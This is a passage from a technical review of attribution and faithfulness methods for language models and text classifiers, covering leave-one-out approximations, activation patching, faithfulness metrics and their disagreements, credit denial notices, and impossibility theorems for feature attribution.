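| TracLLM | 17.26 | 0.64 | 50.23 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 11.24 | 0.39 | 49.81 | 0.56 |

ContextCite had the best LDS, as expected. Its lead over AttriBoT in top-1 drop on Llama is surprising, because nothing can beat exact leave-one-out on that measure. Either AttriBoT's shortcuts often missed the most influential passage, or the two methods ran under different conditions. On Qwen, AttriBoT led.

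### How many model calls are necessary

AttriBoT's shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* how many model calls are needed to approximate every leave-one-out value at once, if the model is stable in a sense they define.

They give each token a deletion weight wᵢ, from 0 for a token that stays to 1 for a token that is absent. For values in between, each attention layer pays proportionally less attention to the token. Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the response for a given list of weights. It has a Taylor series around the intact prompt:

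φ(w) = φ(0) + Σ aᵢwᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

The first-order coefficients aᵢ are ordinary gradients. The later terms describe how the effect of a deletion departs from a straight line and how deletions interact. Write T⁽ʳ⁾ for all the coefficients of degree r together, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ for the root of their summed squares. The stability assumption is

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1

where α(B) must not grow with the length of the prompt. Higher-order effects therefore have to fade quickly, however many tokens there are.

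If this holds, their algorithm estimates all n values to within an error proportional to ε, with a probability of 99%. Up to a constant factor, the number of calls is

min( n, √log(1/ε) / ε )

For a long enough prompt, this number does not depend on n. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that learns about the model only from its outputs and derivatives can succeed with fewer calls, again up to a constant. An algorithm that inspects the network directly might need fewer calls.

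The algorithm computes the first-order terms exactly and estimates the higher-order ones from derivatives in random directions. It then runs the model separately for the tokens whose estimates seem least certain. For an earlier technique adapted to the same problem, the number of calls grows with log(n)/ε².

However, the constants are large. For an ε of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the settings in the proof add up to about 114,000 calls, so the algorithm would save calls only on prompts of more than about 114,000 tokens. Each call also takes more compute than an ordinary run because it computes higher derivatives. In practice, far fewer calls may be enough.

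Liaw and colleagues describe their experiment as only a proof of concept. They asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated, and gave it 12 short passages, one of which said the coating turns blue. They scored that passage exactly and estimated scores for the other 11 using eight random directions. The Taylor coefficients shrank over the first four degrees, as stability requires, but only with the important passage held in place. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the stability assumption holds when the most important passages can vary too.

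### Repeated facts

An exact leave-one-out score can still be misleading. If two passages state the same fact, deleting only one changes little, as with the near-synonyms "great" and "superb", so each passage scores near zero. A user might conclude that the response did not depend on the documents.

Trinh and colleagues found the same pattern in real prompts. They gave models multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages and measured how much the passages improved accuracy. They then measured how much of this gain remained with only the top-ranked passage, and how much was lost when that passage was removed. The table gives the results for Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters.

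| Method | Gain preserved by the top passage alone | Gain lost without the top passage |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 57% | 7% |
| TokenShapley | 62% | 5% |
| AttriBoT | 56% | 7% |
| TracLLM | 86% | 25% |

A single passage was often enough on its own but rarely necessary. Trinh and colleagues explain that when a passage is sufficient but not necessary, the other passages can supply the same information.

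Random deletions reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose a passage appears twice in ContextCite and the response needs only one copy. Each copy then matters only when the other is absent, which is half the time, so each gets about half of the full effect. With five copies, the other four are all absent in only one run out of 16, so each copy gets about a sixteenth, and LASSO may reduce that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to become less reliable when many sentences repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random deletions to check the model's predictions before trusting the scores.

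### Facts that the model already knows

The duplicate may also be in the model's memory. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a question about a command in an older version of pandas, a programming library. The documentation in the prompt supports the answer, but the model may have learned the same fact in training. If so, deleting the documentation has little effect, and the passage gets as low a score as an irrelevant one.

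To test this, they fine-tuned models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared the attributions before and after. Each question had six passages, three from that collection and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. The similarity between the two rankings, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places, was between 0.34 and 0.56 for the 12 combinations of method and model. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.3. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

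Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its importance whatever the model has memorised. But if attribution is supposed to describe what caused a particular response, a faithful score should fall when the model depends less on the passage, as it may after learning the fact. The result does show that a low score can mean at least two things, and a user cannot tell which from the score alone. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways. Comparing them with models fine-tuned on unrelated documents would show how much of the change came from the new knowledge.

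They also adapted the methods to label each passage as knowledge from the context or knowledge from the model's weights. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the correct labels were based only on which collection each passage came from. A model can use a passage whose content it has already learned, so errors in the labels may explain part of the low accuracy.

The ambiguity matters more when removal effects become a training signal. SelfCite (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to cite their context better, using the effect of deleting text as a reward. Trinh and colleagues warn against treating such scores as direct evidence. Such a reward could make a model less likely to cite a passage that supports its answer if the model learned the fact in training or another passage repeats it.

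### Running the model again and reading the result

Many commercial models return text but no probabilities. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, introduce ESCI, a method for such models. It trains two small networks on a model's prompts and responses, and the second network then selects the prompt sentences that influenced a given output sentence. Training takes about 20,000 queries to the model, and attributions after that need none. Their version of LIME for the same setting takes 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total beyond about 20 prompts.

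They test it by generating new text. The model writes a biography from a list of facts, then writes it twice more, once from only the selected facts and once from only the other facts. A separate classifier judges whether each new biography entails the original sentence. The score is the result with the selected facts minus the result without them, so higher is better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table compares this test with one based on token probabilities.

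| Method | Score from token probabilities | Score from entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words between facts and output | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| LIME, using only text | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.145 | 0.120 |
| ESCI | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| Random choice | −0.180 | −0.244 |

Sentence-level leave-one-out scored 0.123 on the entailment test, slightly more than ESCI. Rezaee and colleagues prefer this test because they consider it circular to use token probabilities to evaluate methods that also use them. But circularity cannot explain the largest difference in the table, because word matching does not use the model. They attribute word matching's high score on token probabilities to verbatim phrasing. A model that loses a fact may become less likely to repeat the fact's exact wording even if it can still express the same idea differently.

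But word matching may have found the right sources, since the model was told to use only the listed facts. If so, its low entailment score is a reason to question the entailment test. Even without the facts that ESCI selected, the new biographies had an average entailment score of 0.51 out of 1. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to models' ability to produce plausible text from memory. The scoring rule could also explain it. A biography that leaves out a fact neither entails nor contradicts the original sentence, but the rule discards the neutral verdict, leaving only entailment and contradiction. A score near 0.5 may therefore reflect a missing fact rather than one the model remembered.

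### Activation patching and its approximation

Researchers also estimate the importance of a network's internal components by changing one at a time, much as leave-one-out does with passages. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They then repeat the first run but replace one internal value with the corresponding value from the second, and measure how far the probability of "Paris" falls. Because the replacement value comes from the second prompt, a different second prompt could make different components look important.

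Testing every connection separately takes one run per connection, and large models have billions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

scoreᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − ãᵢ) × ∂z/∂hⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of component i on the first prompt, ãᵢ is its output on the second, hⱼ is the input to component j, and z is the model's output. The formula resembles gradient times input, with the second prompt as the baseline.

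As with AttriBoT, a researcher can compute some exact effects and check the approximation against them. Jantsch and colleagues checked their scores for attention heads this way. AtP* (Kramár and colleagues, 2024) is another method for efficiently finding the components behind a model's behaviour. High agreement shows that the approximation can replace the exact computation, which takes more compute. It also means that the approximation has the same faults as testing components one at a time.

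*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies one such fault in attention layers. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Blocking the first position shifts its weight to the second, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Blocking both of the first two positions shifts the weight to the third and lowers the output to 0.

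Gradients miss the effect too. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, the gradient for the attention score aⱼ, from which the network computes the weight, is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The first position differs from the second by 1 − 1 = 0, and the third has almost no weight, so the gradient for the first position is close to zero. Their correction, GIM, flattens the weights during the backward pass. If the weights became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the formula would give 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08, and the first position would receive some credit.

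GIM also corrects double counting. Let X = 3, and let a layer compute 4X × 5X = 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the result by 180, but the gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it adds the effect through each factor separately. GIM therefore halves the gradient at such multiplications. Third, GIM treats the scaling factor in normalisation layers as constant, since these layers otherwise amplify the remaining components when one becomes weaker.

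Edin and colleagues report the best results so far on the circuit localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark tests whether a selected set of connections preserves a model's performance when values from a different prompt replace those of the other connections. It covers four tasks, including arithmetic and working out which of two people a sentence refers to, on models with 120 million to eight billion parameters. Random selections averaged 0.27 on its main measure. On the two-person task, an existing method that learns which connections to keep scored 0.97 with GPT-2 and 0.98 with Qwen-2.5.

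The benchmark replaces many connections at once, so a method can score well for finding components that back each other up. If methods were scored by agreement with activation patching, finding these components would count as an error. The benchmark still measures how well a method predicts the effects of replacement. Edin and colleagues chose the flattening step by experiment, partly because it best approximated the effect of blocking several attention scores together. Experimenters do not know in advance which components to block together, and testing every combination is impossible.

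## When tests of faithfulness disagree

Tests of faithfulness often rank different attribution methods first, so researchers have begun to evaluate the tests themselves. Because they have no list of correct attributions for an ordinary model, they have used substitutes such as random scores or models with edited knowledge. Researchers have also studied whether the tests measure the same thing.

### Telling attributions from random scores

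Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) noticed that measures of faithfulness could rank the same interpretability methods in opposite orders. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, they compared six of these measures on text classifiers.

They reason that a real attribution method should usually be more faithful than random numbers. Their criterion, diagnosticity, is the probability that a measure F gives the better score to the more faithful of two attributions u and v:

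D(F) = P( F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v )

They estimated it from 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN). In each pair, u came from LIME, leave-one-out, gradients or integrated gradients, and v was random.

| Measure | What it computes | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
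| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation of scores with the probability as top words disappear one after another | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | Correlation of scores with the effect of deleting each word alone | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
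| Most informative token | Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few model runs. Deleting one word rarely changes a label, so most pairs tie on the last measure. Ties count as failures, so the measure's low figure does not mean that it favours random scores.

The main objection is that the comparison assumes the attribution methods are already fairly faithful. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this "paradox". They prove that the estimate is off by less than ε if u is the more faithful attribution with probability above 1 − ε, but they only presume that ε is small. The top three measures are within four percentage points, so even an ε of 0.05 could change their order. Hooker and colleagues found that gradients did worse than random removal on images, which is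 a reason to doubt that ε is small, although that result also comes from a removal test.

The comparison is also partly circular. Leave-one-out supplied about a sixth of the real attributions, and by definition it scores perfectly on the correlation measure. Without the leave-one-out pairs, that measure's average diagnosticity would fall from 69% to about 63%. The other five measures also delete words, which probably raises their diagnosticity on attributions from leave-one-out and LIME.

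Beating random scores is also a weak test, because a measure could pass it and still rank two real methods in the wrong order. As a next step, Chan and colleagues suggest using a transparent model, such as a linear regression, whose correct attributions are known.

### Agreement between methods

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) reject another option, which is to trust whatever most methods agree on. Their paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extends their earlier study of rank correlations to five datasets and reaches the same conclusion.

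Their results include two approximations of Shapley values. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The average τ between the two was 0.47 on the BiLSTM but 0.09 on DistilBERT. If both target the same Shapley values, at least one approximates them poorly on DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP agreed much better with integrated gradients on that model, with an average τ of 0.48. High agreement between two methods can therefore reflect the similarity of their calculations more than their accuracy.

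Low agreement can be misleading too. For one film-review sentence, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average Kendall's τ was 0.01. τ gives every pair of words equal weight, including pairs of words that hardly matter.

Neely and colleagues suggest that people check whether explanations match their intuition for the use at hand. This tests plausibility, not faithfulness. For future work, they propose using artificial data with a single correct ranking.

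### Written explanations with a known reason

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied diagnosticity to measures for explanations that a language model writes, so its results do not show whether comprehensiveness or sufficiency works for attribution scores.

The evaluation edits the model's knowledge rather than using random text, which would not make a sensible unfaithful explanation. One copy of a model is given the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher should be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. In the main experiments, the edit is a statement in the prompt, and the explanations are synthetic texts that mention the edited fact.

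The table shows how often each measure gave the faithful explanation the higher score on two of the four tasks. The models are Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters and Gemma 2 with nine billion.

| Measure | What the experimenter does | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
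| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts errors into the reasoning | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning, which should not change the answer | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP, for reasoning before the answer | Compares SHAP scores for the answer and the explanation | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
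| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a word and checks whether the explanation mentions it | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No measure beat the random baseline of 0.50 on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above 0.50 in five of eight cases. On multi-step reasoning questions, no measure scored significantly above 0.50. Four measures were tested on models with up to 72 billion parameters and showed no clear improvement as model size increased.

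The figures near zero need a different interpretation because simulatability and counterfactual edits give coarse results, which are often the same for both explanations. Ties again count as failures, so a baseline of 0.50 is too high for these measures. Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes/no versions of four measures with versions that use changes in probability. For filler tokens on fact-checking with Qwen, using changes in probability raised the result from 0.008 to 0.824.

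The benchmark also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other. The models nearly always did for fact-checking, but did less than half the time for analogies, so the analogy results mean little. Even on fact-checking, the filler-token test succeeded with Qwen but usually picked the wrong explanation with Gemma. The check also shows only that the model gives the explanation a higher probability, not that the explanation is the reason for its answer. After an edit stating that Rihanna is a researcher, a model might still answer "no" for some other reason.

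Measures for written explanations also conflict. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), two measures gave opposite results on 48% of the explanations for a set of common-sense questions, averaged over four models. Two unrelated measures, each split evenly between yes and no, would disagree 50% of the time. Sun trained models to do better on one measure and checked whether they also improved on others. Sun found only an uneven relationship between two families of measures, and recommends evaluating them together rather than treating them as interchangeable.

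### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose a test for attribution scores that compares two complete texts. They make a small change that leads the classifier to a different label. The model's reasoning must then have changed, they argue, so a faithful attribution should change too. They measure the change as

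distance = (1 − τ) / 2

where τ is a rank correlation that can handle texts with different tokens. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.5, and reversed ones 1. The changes are synonyms, misspellings, or new names and numbers. The table gives results for BERT on SST-2.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Distance, synonyms | Distance, misspellings | Distance, names and numbers |
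|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

LIME and SHAP did well on both the erasure measures and adversarial sensitivity. Gradients ranked fourth on the erasure measures combined and last on adversarial sensitivity, where integrated gradients × input ranked first. Manna and Sett present their adversarial sensitivity test only as a necessary condition for faithfulness.

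It is doubtful even as a necessary condition. Suppose a linear classifier adds 3 for "gripping", 1 for "clever" and −3 for "slow", and labels a review positive if the sum is above zero. In a review with all three words, replacing "gripping" with "tense", worth 1, lowers the sum from 1 to −1 and changes the label. The other two words contribute the same amounts as before. If the attribution explains the score for "positive" both times, "clever" ranks above "slow" both times, and the distance for these two words is 0. If it explains whichever label the model predicts, the signs reverse after the replacement, "slow" ranks above "clever", and the distance is 1.

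The sign reversal may explain much of the table, because a gradient norm has no signs to reverse. It would also fit the results on AG News, where every method except gradients had smaller distances. AG News has more than two labels, so a new label does not simply reverse the scores. Random scores would give an average distance of about 0.5, well above that of gradients and close to that of integrated gradients, so a high distance does not rule out random scores.

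The test also relies partly on erasure, because its search for synonyms starts with the words whose removal most affects the prediction. To exclude out-of-distribution texts, Manna and Sett keep only those on which the model is at least 70% confident, but Feng and colleagues had found that models can be very confident about nonsense.

### One model, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings even when every calculation is exact. Their proof uses a single model with four features, here treated as words.

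The model's score is 20 when all four words are present. Removing word 1 alone lowers it by 12, word 2 by 3, word 3 by 2, and word 4 by 1. With only two words left, the score is 1 for words 1 and 2, 7 for words 2 and 3, 6 for words 3 and 4, and 5 for words 1 and 4. The table compares three attributions. Infidelity uses single deletions, and the other two measures use the two words that each attribution ranks highest.

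| Attribution | Scores for words 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

B's top words are 2 and 3. Keeping only those gives a sufficiency of 20 − 7 = 13, and removing them gives a comprehensiveness of 20 − 5 = 15. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting the single deletions, (10² + 1² + 1² + 0²)/4 = 25.5.

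Attribution A is best on infidelity because its scores are the leave-one-out scores. B is best on sufficiency, and C is best on comprehensiveness. Adding a word never lowers this model's score, so the changes in ranking do not depend on the model behaving erratically.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To locate the source of such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues write measures in a common form, which they call a faithfulness functional:

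faithfulness(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The assessment ℓ defines what counts as a good response from the model to each altered input, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. Eight measures can be rewritten in this form without changing how each ranks explanations. The table shows five of them.

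| Measure | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | Fall in the score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Fall in the score, with the sign reversed | Mean |
| AOPC | Texts with more and more top-ranked parts altered | Fall in the score | Mean |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change, with the sign reversed | Mean |
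| Faithfulness correlation | Texts with random sets of a fixed size removed | The fall in the score, paired with the sum of the removed words' attributions | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons. The form does not cover ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why measures might disagree. Researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, they may share a concept but specify it differently, or they may measure the same quantity imperfectly. The paper argues that the second reason best explains the disagreement among the eight measures it rewrites. These measures share a concept, since they all check a claim about the model against its outputs, but the claims differ and so do the quantities measured.

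They also argue that an explanation must make a definite claim to be accurate. Highlighting "great" and "superb" could mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Similarly, a list of scores could be read as predicting the effects of changes or only as ranking the words. On this view, faithfulness is not fully defined until someone says what the explanation is for, and a measure is appropriate if it tests the claim required for that use.

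### Poor measures of one target

The opposing view is that some tests are bad. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues (2020) found that popular faithfulness measures often ranked methods in opposite orders, and that some depended heavily on settings whose influence their inventors had not documented. If two versions of a test are supposed to measure the same thing, and their results differ because of an arbitrary setting, the difference is an error, not a second legitimate meaning of faithfulness.

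Several results support this view. Chan and colleagues note that the number of words deleted before a label changes depends on the model's bias between classes. If the model gives an empty text the same label as the original, the label may never change, however good the ranking. The filler-token test rarely separated Zaman and Srivastava's explanations when it returned yes or no, but often did on the same task when it used probabilities. Huang and Chan's correction to the soft measures also addresses a fault, since multiplying all scores by a constant should not make a ranking more faithful.

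The functional cannot be used to distinguish such faults from legitimate choices. Shanklin and colleagues argue that because their rewritten measures match the originals exactly, the differences lie in what each one measures. But a badly designed measure can also be rewritten exactly, so the match does not rule out design faults. Shanklin and colleagues do leave open that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could be errors in one setting and matters of specification in another.

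Sarpong and Commey recommend using several diverse measures and reporting where they disagree. Combining the measures should reduce noise if they are all noisy readings of one quantity. But if they test different claims, a combined ranking, such as the one Manna and Sett computed from the erasure measures, gives no clear result for any of them. In the four-word example, a user could not choose between A, B and C from any average.

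### Credit denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit refusals, which lenders have a legal duty to explain accurately. A US lender must state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and under official guidance these must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. Nair and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed choosing the reasons by grouping related features into factors and comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. They use Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

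Shanklin and colleagues turn this procedure into a faithfulness measure that ranks notices of a given length in the same order. The measure replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlates the fall in the score with the share of the notice's factors in each group. This makes the choice of reference and the treatment of interactions visible.

A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, and should show the applicant where it fell short. Both aims favour comparing the applicant with a reference close to the approval threshold. One of the regulator's example methods uses people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

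Interactions between features are harder. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the predicted risk by 4 points in log-odds, but neither does so alone.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor changes to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
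| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and credit inquiries. If the credit use figure were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it, even though correcting it would reduce the risk most. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so both can rank low. Similarly, deleting "great" has little effect while "superb" remains.

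Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to treat interactions, and they leave the assessment and aggregation for future work. Even for lending, which has detailed rules, they could therefore justify only one of the choices they examined. A lender can use their framework to see what it still has to defend, but not yet to select a measure.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

An applicant may also read a notice as advice about what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution scores can be useless for deciding what to change. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature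 gets the score it would get alone.

Two models of a single feature can get the same score but respond differently to small changes. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input be x = 2. Model F is x/2, which rises steadily to 1. Model G rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 1 at x = 2. Completeness forces a score of 1 for both models. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises F's output and lowers G's. An applicant could learn which way to change x from the gradients, which are 0.5 for F and −1 for G, but not from the score.

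The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and guesses which of two behaviours the model has near the input. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of guessing correctly when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Even a coin flip reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both.

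The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over a range around the input, that the baseline includes values outside that range, and that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Words that are only present or absent cannot vary over a range, so the result applies more directly to small changes in embeddings than to deletion. The result also does not make the scores wrong, since in the example either model's output falls by exactly 1 if x changes to the baseline.

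The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if changing the feature would change the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

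Their suggested way out is to define the behaviour of interest and test for it directly by running the model. To find out whether a feature affects the output, a user can try n random values of it. If the output cannot change faster than a rate L, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range searched and ε is the smallest effect that counts. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. For ten features that may interact, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

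Many practical questions need far fewer runs of the model. A lender can run it once with a corrected figure for credit use to find out whether that figure would have led to approval. But to find out which factors mattered most, the lender must first decide which changes to compare and how to divide their joint effects among the factors.
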